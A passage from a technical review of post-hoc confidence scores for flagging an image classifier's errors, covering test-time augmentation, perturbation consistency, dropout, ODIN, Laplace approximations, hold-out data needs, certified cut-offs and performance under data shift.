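CANARY improves on MSP, so a distance to only correct examples can help if it is suitably combined with MSP. But the gains are small, and MSP receives most of the weight, from 0.70 on EfficientNet-B4 to 0.95 on ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points, but only about 0.2 points of that gain remained after combining the distance with MSP, so most of what the distance measured was already in the output.

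The gains were larger on networks where MSP ranked errors poorly. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that were fine-tuned differently, the one with the worse MSP gained 0.42 percentage points and the other gained 0.08. These networks also tend to gain most from better use of the logits, and Shin and Kim did not compare CANARY with the logit margin, a tuned temperature or MaxLogit-pNorm. Some of CANARY's advantage may therefore be available without the features.

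CANARY cannot detect an error if the image is typical of the wrong class. If a dog image has features just like those of a cat image, its distance to correctly classified cats is small and the prediction seems safe. Heng and Soh's scores could flag such an image if the classifier had made similar mistakes on the training data, but Shin and Kim did not include those scores in their comparison.

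## Is it worth running the frozen model more than once per input?

Running a frozen network several times on one input, with slight changes to the image or the network, shows how its output changes. A score that needs seven passes takes at least seven times as much computation for each photograph in the picture archive. Averaging confidence over altered copies of the image has ranked errors best. Counting how often the predicted label changes does worse than MSP, except on some corrupted or manipulated images.

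### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation runs the classifier on altered copies of the input, for example mirrored or shifted by a few pixels. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, keep the label $\hat y$ from the original image and average the probability it receives over all $K$ versions, the original included:

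$$s(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{\hat y}(x_k).$$

Suppose a classifier gives its predicted label for one photograph a probability of 0.95 on the original and 0.96 and 0.94 on two copies. For a second photograph, the probabilities are 0.97 on the original and 0.70 and 0.55 on the copies. MSP uses only the original, so it ranks the second photograph higher. Averaging all three probabilities ranks the first higher, with 0.95 against 0.74.

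Many systems also use the averaged probabilities to choose the label. This changes the predictions, so the result is no longer a post-hoc confidence score. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) examines how plain averaging can turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich measured ranking on a scale from 0 for the worst possible order to 100 for a perfect one.

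| Network and data | Versions per image | MSP | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| VGG-8, CIFAR-100 | 40 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| VGG-8, SVHN | 17 | 69.0 | 83.9 |
| ResNeXt, ImageNet | 24 | 86.2 | 87.3 |

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the extra passes raised coverage at a 1% error rate from 17% to 56%. MSP was unusually poor there, and the study did not test the logit margin or a tuned temperature, which might have achieved some of the same gain in a single pass. On ImageNet, 24 times as many passes raised coverage at a 1% error rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

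The method needs no access to the network's internals, but it assumes that the altered copies still show the same class and look like images the network can handle. Mirroring suits photographs of animals but not digits. On SVHN, the MSP of the mirrored image alone scored 38.6, compared with 68.1 for the original. Bahat and Shakhnarovich therefore chose the alterations separately for each dataset, using a small held-out set.

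Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found that even with standard alterations, choosing labels by averaging lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on pathology images by 31.6 percentage points. Medeiros attributes the drop mainly to differences between the altered copies and the training images, made worse by batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from training. Keeping the label predicted for the original image avoids this drop, but the confidence score would still average outputs from copies that the network handles badly.

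### Counting changes instead of averaging

A prediction that changes when the image rotates by two degrees seems fragile, which suggests using stability itself as the score. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes:

- a rotation of 2°
- 10% more brightness
- 10% more contrast
- faint random noise
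- a slight blur
- JPEG compression

For each image, they computed the share $S$ of the six copies that kept the original label and the average absolute change $D$ in the top probability. Their consistency score is

$$\tfrac12S+\tfrac12(1-D).$$

If five of the six copies keep the label and the top probability changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

The study covered 201 evaluations, with three random seeds for each combination of model and data. The data were CIFAR-10, two other sets of natural images and a set of retinal scans. Most of the models had a new linear last layer on frozen ImageNet features, but the 14 "native" networks were trained end to end on CIFAR-10. The table gives average error AUROC.

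| Models (evaluations) | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability $S$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (48) | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers (36) | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Native CIFAR-10 networks (42) | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 architectures (39) | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers (36) | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

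Consistency detected errors less well than MSP in every family. For the frozen convolutional networks, it trailed by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency needs seven forward passes, and in practice it took 8 to 15 times as long as one pass.

Even choosing the best weight between $S$ and $D$ on the test data improved AUROC by less than 0.001. The best alternative definition of $D$ reached an AUROC of only 0.833 on the frozen convolutional networks, and stronger image changes made the score worse. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, where an additional check would be most valuable, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, about the same as chance.

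### Why a changed label repeats the margin

Kalita and Singh explain this result with an inequality. Write $z$ for the logits of the original image, $z'$ for those of an altered copy, and $\Delta=z'-z$ for the change. Suppose the label changes from $\hat y$ to $j$. Then $z'_j\ge z'_{\hat y}$, and rearranging gives

$$z_{\hat y}-z_j\le\Delta_j-\Delta_{\hat y}.$$

The left side is at least the logit margin $\gamma$, because $j$ was at best the runner-up. The right side is at most $|\Delta_j|+|\Delta_{\hat y}|$. For any two non-negative numbers, $a+b\le\sqrt2\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and changes in the other logits can only make $\Delta$ longer. Therefore

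$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

A prediction with a margin of 4 can change only if the logits move by a Euclidean distance of at least 2.83. If the logits of right and wrong predictions move by similar amounts, mostly those with small margins will change, and the original output already shows which those are.

Consistency could still add information if the logits of wrong predictions moved further than those of right predictions with the same margin. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images from 84 evaluations into tenths by margin. Within each tenth, the size of the logit change separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. Adding the size of the change and label stability to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.003.

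The inequality also lets a user limit the risk of accepting an unstable label while running the model only once per new image. The user first measures $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$ on a set of unlabelled images, takes the largest value over the six changes for each image, and sets a cut-off near the 95th percentile of these values. For a new image from the same source, there is then at most a 5% chance that its margin exceeds the cut-off and one of the changes still alters its label. In the 84 evaluations, 23% of the images had margins above the cut-off, and 98.9% of their labels were correct, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The guarantee covers only stability, so a stable label can still be wrong. The rule also does not improve the ranking, because it only applies a threshold to the margin.

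This argument applies less to averaging, because the averaged confidence also depends on the direction of the change. Of two changes of the same length, one can raise the probability of the predicted class and the other can lower it. On the 14 native CIFAR-10 networks, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies reached an error AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for MSP and 0.921 for the margin. But on the mixed set of architectures, it tied with MSP at 0.865. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas counting disagreements gives a noisier version of information already in the output. They did not test why the benefit disappeared in the mixed set.

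### Noise and deliberate attacks

Consistency is more useful when something has inflated the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted with four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur was the most useful change to the input, and on its own it gave an AUROC of 0.878 under noise, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on it. Across all 19 kinds of corruption, however, consistency did slightly worse than MSP.

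Adversarial images contain tiny alterations chosen to make a network fail. When an attack could change each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255, the consistency score distinguished clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. MSP scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. A score measuring how far the features moved under the same six changes had an AUROC of 0.91.

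An attacker who knows about the detector can also optimise for stability. With a limit of 4 steps, this lowered the consistency score's AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction, down from 98%. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger versions of this attack. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines consistency under mirroring and cropping with energy and a gradient-based measure of fragility. It had a higher average AUROC on attacked images than 15 other post-hoc detectors on each of four ImageNet networks, but the attacks were not designed to evade it.

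### Leaving dropout on

Another approach keeps the image the same and varies the network by leaving dropout on after training. Each pass drops different activations, so the output varies. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measures the variance of the predicted class's probability over many passes and treats low variance as high confidence. The paper applies dropout only in the last fully connected layer, so the earlier layers need to run only once.

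On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting risk-coverage curves were nearly identical to those of MSP. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was more than 20%, compared with 10% for MSP. The way variance depends on probability may explain the difference. If dropout shifts the logits by random amounts of typical size $s$, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many classes, the predicted class's probability $p_1$ varies by about

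$$s\,p_1(1-p_1).$$

This is the same for $p_1=0.2$ as for $p_1=0.8$, so a very doubtful prediction can look as safe as a fairly confident one. The top probability is seldom that low with ten classes, but it often can be with 1,000.

Later tests found no advantage either. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), 100 passes gave an error rate of 2.92% at 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.89% for MSP. Galil and colleagues ran 30 passes on MobileNet and VGG networks for ImageNet and found consistently worse rankings. The method also requires dropout layers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used the existing ones in the language model BERT but had to add dropout to the last layer of its image networks. The resulting scores were slightly worse than MSP's.

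### A small step along the gradient

ODIN, the method of Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes the image in a direction that depends on the network. It computes how each pixel affects the predicted class's probability, moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ to raise that probability, and scores the new image:

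$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\bigr).$$

ODIN's input perturbation, a step of size $\varepsilon$, takes a backward pass and a second forward pass, so the user needs access to the network's gradients. Liang and colleagues designed ODIN to detect unfamiliar images, whose scores tend to rise less after the step. They tuned $\varepsilon$ and the temperature $T$ on 1,000 such images for each test set. The step seems to help ODIN little in detecting errors on familiar images. *DOCTOR* searched for settings that suited this task and chose an $\varepsilon$ of zero, which reduces ODIN to MSP with a temperature of 1.3.

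The gradient-based version of *DOCTOR* replaces the class probability with its own estimate of the odds of an error. As published, the formula moves the image in the direction that raises those odds, so it lowers confidence where ODIN raises it. The table gives results for $D_\alpha$, the rule equivalent to the Gini index, with a temperature of 1. The last two columns show the share of correct predictions rejected to catch 95% of the errors.

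| Data | Error AUROC, no step | With step | Correct predictions rejected, no step | With step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 17.9% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.870 | 0.882 | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.849 | 0.861 | 45.8% | 43.3% |
| SVHN | 0.923 | 0.930 | 38.6% | 36.6% |

The improvement appears on all four datasets with the same $\varepsilon$. But *DOCTOR* had no validation data and chose this value because it gave good average results on the test sets, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. They are also smaller than some of the discrepancies in *DOCTOR*'s other AUROCs.

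### Uncertainty about the last layer

A Laplace approximation estimates how precisely the training data determine the weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, recommend applying it only to the last layer of a trained network. The features $\phi(x)$ stay fixed, and a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights replaces the single set of weights. Its covariance, as *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) defines it, is

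$$\Sigma=(H+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights and $\lambda$ is a constant that limits how far the weights can vary. Where the loss curves sharply, the data determine the weights well and the variance is small.

With two classes and a single weight vector, the logit margin for a new input then has variance $v=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$, and a standard approximation to the average probability is

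$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}.$$

A margin of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if $v=0$ but 0.79 if $v=10$. So each input gets its own temperature, which is higher when the input's features point in directions that the training data left uncertain. With more classes, the adjustment can change which class has the highest probability, so a post-hoc score has to keep the original label.

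Fitting requires training data, a linear last layer and a choice of $\lambda$. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the full covariance would have about four trillion entries, so Daxberger and colleagues approximate it with two much smaller matrices. After fitting, a prediction takes hardly any longer than an ordinary forward pass.

The experiments tested calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, not the ranking of errors. On a CIFAR-10 network, the method lowered average confidence on unfamiliar images from 76% to 69%, but the AUROC for detecting them rose only from 0.921 to 0.922. The method also may not help the underconfident ImageNet classifiers, because their rankings improved with temperatures below 1 and this correction can only act like a temperature above 1.

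### When an ensemble counts as post-hoc

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. If only one network exists, building an ensemble means training the others from scratch, which post-hoc methods avoid. If the others already exist, no training is necessary. Daxberger and colleagues, for example, built ensembles from models that a benchmark's creators had released. A user who wants to leave the predictions unchanged can keep one network's labels and score each label by the average probability that all the networks give it. Each extra network adds a forward pass per input.

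Bahat and Shakhnarovich compared an ensemble with test-time augmentation on STL-10, a set of natural images. On their 100-point scale, MSP scored 91.7 for one network and 92.2 for an ensemble of five. Averaging over altered copies of each image raised the single network's score to 93.0 and the ensemble's to 93.2. The ensemble's predictions differed from the single network's, so their scores did not rank the same errors. Still, someone with only one network could get a comparable ranking without training four more, though this would take more than 30 passes per image instead of five.

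## What hold-out data does each family need?

Most post-hoc methods need data even though they don't retrain the classifier. The picture archive may need photographs to fit or tune the score, set the cut-off and measure the result. The table lists what each family of scores needs beyond the trained network. Its last row covers the cut-off, which is a separate matter whatever the score.

| Family | Data needed | Where the data must come from |
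|---|---|---|
| Fixed output scores (MSP, logit margin, entropy) | None | – |
| Scores with one or two tuned settings (temperature, $p$, choice of image alterations) | A small labelled set, often a few hundred examples | The same source as the inputs in use, and not the training set |
| One-sided distances (Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour, Trust Score) | Stored training features or their class averages, with class labels for all but the plain nearest-neighbour score | The classifier's training set |
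| Learned scores (Rel-U, RED, ConfidNet, $\Delta$-KNN, $\Delta$-MDS) | Labelled predictions that include enough mistakes | Ideally new examples from the source in use, though several methods make do with the training set |
| Guaranteed error rate for any score | A further labelled set, from hundreds to thousands of examples | Independent draws from the inputs in use, with no part in fitting or tuning the score |

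Unlabelled photographs are enough to choose a cut-off for its coverage, but choosing one for its error rate requires labels, even if the score itself needs no data.

### Why mistakes are the scarce resource

The *ShiftGuard* study trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and set aside three labelled sets of 1,000 images each for its confidence scores. The network misclassified 69, 76 and 81 images in the three sets. Chance alone produces differences of that size, since the standard deviation of such a count is about 8. Labelling 1,000 images therefore yields only about 70 examples of the errors a meta-model has to recognise. Finding one error takes about 14 labels at 93% accuracy and 100 at 99%, so the shortage gets worse as the classifier improves.

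A network that has fitted its training set makes few mistakes on it, so the training images are a poor substitute for hold-out data, even though they already have labels. The final training loss in *ShiftGuard* was 0.0068. When a prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that image is at least $\ln 2=0.69$. Therefore at most 0.0068/0.69 of the training images, or about 440 of 45,000, can be misclassified. The same network would misclassify about 3,200 of 45,000 new images.

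The remaining training mistakes also don't represent the mistakes the network makes on new data. An image that it still gets wrong after 40 passes is likely to be mislabelled or very odd, while a typical mistake on new data is an ordinary cat that looks somewhat like a dog. Training also pulls the features of training images towards their own class, so distances measured on those images are too small. For this reason, *ShiftGuard* used one set of images to compute its class averages and another to fit the regression that uses the distances.

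### Learning from the training set anyway

ConfidNet trains on the classifier's own training images. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, so every image supplies a graded target and ConfidNet depends less on the classifier's mistakes. Corbière and colleagues also note that data augmentation can continue while ConfidNet trains. The altered images should produce some additional doubtful predictions. Neither measure helps much if the classifier is nearly certain of almost every training image, because nearly all the targets are then close to 1.

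The Dirichlet meta-model of Shen and colleagues learns from class labels, so its training data need not include any examples the frozen classifier gets wrong. But its training objective doesn't take the classifier's errors into account, so the method depends on the meta-model being uncertain about the same inputs the classifier misclassifies.

Heng and Soh's scores use whatever mistakes the classifier makes on its training set. $\Delta$-KNN needs at least as many mistakes as the number of neighbours it uses, usually 25, and $\Delta$-MDS needs some for every class. Even when there are enough, the mistakes can still be unrepresentative, which may explain why the distances ranked errors so badly on the ResNet-50 when used without the logit margin.

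A zero-shot model, which assigns classes without having trained on labelled examples of them, avoids this problem. CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so the whole ImageNet training set is hold-out data for it. If its accuracy on those 1.28 million images is about the same as its 80.4% accuracy on the test images, they supply about 250,000 mistakes. However, these scores need a great many labelled images, and the appeal of a zero-shot classifier is that it needs none.

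### How little is enough for tuning?

Cattelan and Silva measured how smaller tuning sets affect their scores. For ImageNet, they used all or part of the 5,000 images they had reserved for tuning. On a ResNet-50, tested over 50 random splits, MaxLogit-pNorm came close to its best performance with fewer than 500 images, or less than one for every two classes. On a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100, it needed fewer than 100. The table gives the average gain in NAURC over MSP across all 84 ImageNet classifiers for three sizes of tuning set.

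| Score | What is tuned | 5,000 images | 1,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit-pNorm | $p$ | 0.0686 | 0.0680 | 0.0672 |
| Negative entropy after p-norm | $p$ and temperature | 0.0677 | 0.0649 | 0.0627 |
| MSP after p-norm | $p$ and temperature | 0.0680 | 0.0644 | 0.0584 |
| MSP, fitted to AURC | Temperature | 0.0577 | 0.0557 | 0.0520 |
| MSP, fitted to likelihood | Temperature | 0.0367 | 0.0366 | 0.0361 |
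| Logit margin | Nothing | 0.0553 | 0.0551 | 0.0553 |

With 500 images instead of 5,000, MaxLogit-pNorm loses 2% of its gain and MSP after p-norm loses 14%. MSP after p-norm also becomes erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.0068 across ten random splits, compared with 0.0014 for MaxLogit-pNorm.

The number of candidates explains most of this. A network with 80% accuracy makes about 100 errors on 500 images, and AURC depends on where those 100 fall in the ranking. MaxLogit-pNorm chooses among about ten values of $p$, while MSP after p-norm tries 300 temperatures for each value, so some combination is likely to fit those particular errors by chance. Fitting the temperature to likelihood gains less but is much steadier, because every image, not just the errors, contributes to the likelihood. With 500 images, a temperature tuned for AURC does slightly worse on average than the logit margin,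 which needs no hold-out data.

More flexibility can do harm well before the data run out. With 1,000 images, MSP after p-norm gained 0.0663 when $p$ was simply set to 5, and 0.0644 when $p$ was tuned as well. Even MaxLogit-pNorm did marginally better with $p$ fixed at 5 than with $p$ tuned on 1,000 images. Cattelan and Silva also tried adding a tuned constant to the centred logits. It made no difference with 5,000 images and slightly reduced the gain with 1,000. An archive with only a few hundred labels could therefore set $p$ to 5 and keep the labels for the comparison with MSP. (The value 5 comes from the same 84 networks, so it is a sensible default for ImageNet and less certain elsewhere.)

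That comparison is less reliable with so few images. *ShiftGuard* drew 2,000 random resamples of its 10,000 test images, which included 708 errors, and compared the scores on each resample. The 95% interval for the difference in error AUROC between its regressions with and without distance ran from −0.049 to −0.035, a margin of 0.007 on either side. With a tenth of the images, the margin would be about three times as wide, or 0.022. For that comparison, 1,000 images would therefore be enough to detect a loss of 0.04 but not to confirm a gain of 0.01. Scores that rank predictions almost identically are easier to compare, because chance affects both in the same way. The interval for entropy against MSP, for example, was less than 0.001 wide.

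### Learned scores need more

Rel-U learns one number for each pair of classes, and Dadalto and colleagues say it needs hundreds or a few thousand labelled examples. They tuned it on part of the test set, which the classifier had not seen, and evaluated it on the rest. To isolate the effect of tuning-set size, they fixed the temperature at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5 and switched off the input perturbation. Detection generally improved as the tuning set grew, more so on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

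The difference between the two datasets is expected, given the number of mistakes available to estimate each matrix entry. The ResNet-34 is 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, so it misclassifies about 46 of 1,000 images, and the matrix has 45 free entries. On CIFAR-100, where its accuracy is 79.0%, it misclassifies about 210 of 1,000 images, but the matrix has 4,950 free entries, so most pairs of classes will hardly appear among the mistakes.

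For their own scores, Heng and Soh varied how much of the ImageNet training set they used to supply right and wrong examples for CLIP. The image and mistake counts below are approximate, and the last two columns give NAURC on plain ImageNet.

| Share used | Labelled images | Mistakes among them | $\Delta$-KNN plus margin | $\Delta$-MDS plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,300 | 250 | 0.245 | – |
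| 1% | 13,000 | 2,500 | 0.229 | 0.638 |
| 10% | 128,000 | 25,000 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| 50% | 640,000 | 126,000 | 0.188 | 0.198 |
| 100% | 1,280,000 | 251,000 | 0.187 | 0.197 |

Heng and Soh describe both methods as surprisingly stable. At the top of the table, $\Delta$-KNN is stable mostly because of the margin, which reaches 0.246 by itself. With 1,300 images the distances add almost nothing, perhaps because the 25 nearest mistakes are a tenth of all mistakes and no longer very near. The sum achieves 29% of its full gain over the margin with 13,000 images and 78% with 128,000.

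$\Delta$-MDS fails more abruptly. At 1%, it has two or three mistakes to estimate each class's average from. A class with a single mistake has that mistake as its average, so it contributes nothing to the estimate of the spread. The resulting score is worse than MSP, which has a NAURC of 0.542 on CLIP. Heng and Soh could not run it at 0.1%, where there is roughly one image per class.

Someone whose network has fitted its training set could instead build the two groups from new labelled images. An 80%-accurate classifier makes about 1,000 mistakes on 5,000 new images, and these would at least be the right kind of mistake. Heng and Soh did not try this, and the table suggests that 1,000 mistakes would help only a little with 1,000 classes.

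### A cut-off with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose the archive checks 100 labelled photographs above some cut-off and finds one wrong label. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial bound to say how high it could plausibly be. If $k$ of $n$ accepted predictions are wrong, the bound $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta,$$

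where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$. With $n=100$, $k=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the solution is $b=0.0466$. At that error rate, the chance of no errors among 100 predictions is 0.8% and the chance of exactly one is 4.1%, which together make 5%. The archive can claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 4.7%.

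When no accepted prediction is wrong, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$, so a lower error target requires many more labels. At 95% confidence, a 2% target requires 149 accepted photographs without an error, and a 0.1% target requires 2,995.

The bound applies to a cut-off fixed in advance, whereas the archive wants the lowest cut-off that meets its target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm searches for it:

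1. Sort the $m$ labelled examples by confidence and place the cut-off in the middle.
2. Count the accepted predictions and the errors among them, and compute the bound.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the cut-off to accept more. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

The search takes $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps, or 13 for 5,000 examples. Each step uses $\delta/13$ in place of $\delta$, so the chance that any of the 13 bounds is false is at most $\delta$. The guarantee holds however bad the score is, but a bad score reduces the coverage. The search works best when the error rate falls as the cut-off rises. With the plain MSP of EfficientNet-V2-XL, the error rate rises again at the strictest cut-offs, so the search may stop at a cut-off whose bound exceeds the target. The algorithm returns the bound along with the cut-off, so the user can see whether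 the target was met.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a VGG-16 with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used half of the 10,000 test images to set the cut-off, with $\delta=0.001$, and the other half to check it. For a target error rate of 1%, the cut-off accepted 78.6% of the second half, with an error rate of 0.92%. For a 5% target, it accepted 96.0%, with an error rate of 4.86%.

The coverage is encouraging, but the published bounds appear too low. For the 1% target, the cut-off accepted 78.2% of the first half with an error rate of 0.79%, or about 31 errors in 3,911 predictions. The equation above then gives a bound of 1.3% at $\delta=0.001$, and 1.5% when that $\delta$ is split across the 13 steps, but the published bound is 0.99%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time, so the evidence for the 1% guarantee is much weaker than 99.9%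 confidence. The test errors are also close to the target, whereas a guarantee that strict should leave a wide gap.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes the smallest cut-off that controls the error rate on the calibration data and bounds the probability that the next accepted prediction is wrong. The bound depends on how stable the chosen cut-off is when the data change slightly. Because this probability is an average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn, an unlucky set can still give a cut-off with too many errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee limits the chance of drawing such a set, so an archive that will set its cut-off once and keep it for years has more reason to prefer their guarantee.

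### Certifying with 250 to 1,000 images

*ShiftGuard* measures how many predictions can be accepted under such a guarantee when labels are few. It compared five scores on its ResNet-18: MSP, entropy, a feature-space distance, and two logistic regressions that combine them. For each score, it used the fitting images to fix 21 possible cut-offs in advance. It computed binomial bounds on the first 250, the first 500 and all 1,000 of its calibration images. This gives 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules, and each bound uses $\delta=0.05/315$ so that all of them hold together with 95% confidence. The table shows the share of test images accepted by the most permissive rule whose bound was at most 5%.

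| Score | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP and entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP, entropy and distance | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | None | None | 62.0% |

With 1,000 calibration images, entropy's best rule accepted 846 and made 15 errors, an observed error rate of 1.8% with a bound of 4.03%. The bound would have been about 2.7% if entropy at this cut-off had been the only rule considered, so the allowance for the other 314 rules accounts for at least half the gap between the observed rate and the bound. On the test set, the rule's error rate was 2.05%, well below the target. The three-signal regression had an error rate of 2.21% at its lower coverage.

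The bound explains the blanks at 250 images. To certify a 5% error rate at this strictness, a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images with no error, or at least 220 with one. With two errors, it fails even if it accepts all 250. A score that ranks a few wrong predictions near the top can therefore hardly pass, and adding distance to the regression produced such a score.

Luck probably contributed too. At 70% coverage, entropy's error rate on the test set was 0.61%, which implies about one error among some 177 accepted calibration images and roughly a one-in-three chance of none. The three-signal regression had an error rate of 1.59%, so its chance of no errors was about 6%. Another draw of 250 images could easily have left entropy without a certificate as well, so the contrast between 71% for entropy and no certificate for the regression overstates how different the two scores are.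 The three budgets also come from the same set of 1,000 images, and the study used only one dataset and one training run.

In another respect, the comparison favours the three-signal regression, which used 2,000 more labelled images, 1,000 for the class averages and 1,000 for fitting. Entropy needs no fitting, so those images could have been used for calibration instead. Entropy's test error rate at 90% coverage was 3.12%. At that rate, 3,000 calibration images would give about 84 errors in 2,700 accepted predictions and a bound of about 4.5%, low enough to certify 90% coverage instead of 84.8%.

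Every score would need fewer hold-out images if the list of rules were shorter. With one score, one budget and 21 cut-offs, 118 accepted images without an error are enough for the 5% target. With a single cut-off, 59 are enough. *ShiftGuard* used a long list because it compared methods, but a user who has already chosen a score doesn't need one.

### When one set does every job

Using the same few labelled examples to fit the score, choose the cut-off and report the result can make the score look much better than it is. In $\Delta$-KNN, for example, every stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. If the test uses the stored examples, each correct prediction has a distance of zero to the correct group and each mistake has a distance of zero to the wrong group. The logarithms then make the score plus infinity for every correct prediction and minus infinity for every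 mistake. Error AUROC is therefore a perfect 1, even for the ResNet-50, where the same score does much worse than the margin on new images.

Choosing the cut-off on reused data causes a mistake that is harder to notice. Suppose the archive wants at most 5% errors and tries 20 scores, each of which accepts 100 labelled photographs and has a true error rate of 6%, so none meets the target. For any one score, the chance of seeing at most one error, which gives the bound of 4.7% worked out above, is only 1.5%. If the scores err independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 shows so few errors is 26%. The archive would pick that score and report with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%, which is false. Real scores overlap, which lowers the 26% figure, but the archive may also try more than 20, which raises it.

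Calibration data can sometimes be reused safely. *ShiftGuard* chose among its cut-offs on the calibration images themselves, but its bounds remain valid because it fixed all 315 rules before seeing those labels and accounted for every rule in the bounds. The list of rules must include everything the user would have been willing to pick. A temperature or meta-model fitted to the calibration labels is not on a list fixed in advance, so it needs its own data.

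An archive with 1,000 labelled hold-out photographs should probably use most of them to set the cut-off. Shrinking the tuning set from 5,000 images to 500 reduced MaxLogit-pNorm's gain by only 2%, while halving the calibration set from 1,000 to 500 reduced entropy's coverage by four percentage points. A certified cut-off also makes a separate test set less necessary, since the bound already applies to the error rate on new photographs from the same source.

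## Do the gains survive a change in the data?

The picture archive tunes its score and sets its cut-off on photographs from one source. Later it may receive blurred scans of familiar objects, or photographs of objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. The blurred scans are a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the classes stay the same. The unfamiliar objects are a semantic shift, and the network gets all of them wrong because none of its labels is correct.

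Either change could affect the new score's lead over MSP, the quality of its ranking, and the error rate at the old cut-off. The new score can stay ahead of MSP while both scores get worse, and the error rate at the old cut-off can rise even if the ranking doesn't change.

### Tuning on clean images, testing on altered ones

Cattelan and Silva tuned their scores only on 5,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and then tested them on two other datasets. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original procedure. ImageNet-C contains copies of the original photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

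Networks that gained from MaxLogit-pNorm on ImageNet gained by similar amounts on ImageNetV2. The ranking got worse for every network, but by about as much as expected from the drop in accuracy. On ImageNet, less accurate networks tended to have higher NAURCs, and the results on ImageNetV2, and on ImageNet-C for six of the networks, follow the same trend.

The next table gives the largest coverage at which a ResNet-50's accepted predictions are still 80.8% accurate, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. A perfect ranking would accept every correct prediction first, then incorrect ones until the accuracy fell to 80.8%.

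| Test images | Accuracy on all images | MSP | MSP with tuned temperature | MaxLogit-pNorm | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% | 72.9% |

At corruption level 2, MaxLogit-pNorm accepts 63 more images per thousand than MSP at the same error rate, which closes about 30% of the gap between MSP and a perfect ranking. The tuned temperature helps on the corrupted images but not on ImageNetV2.

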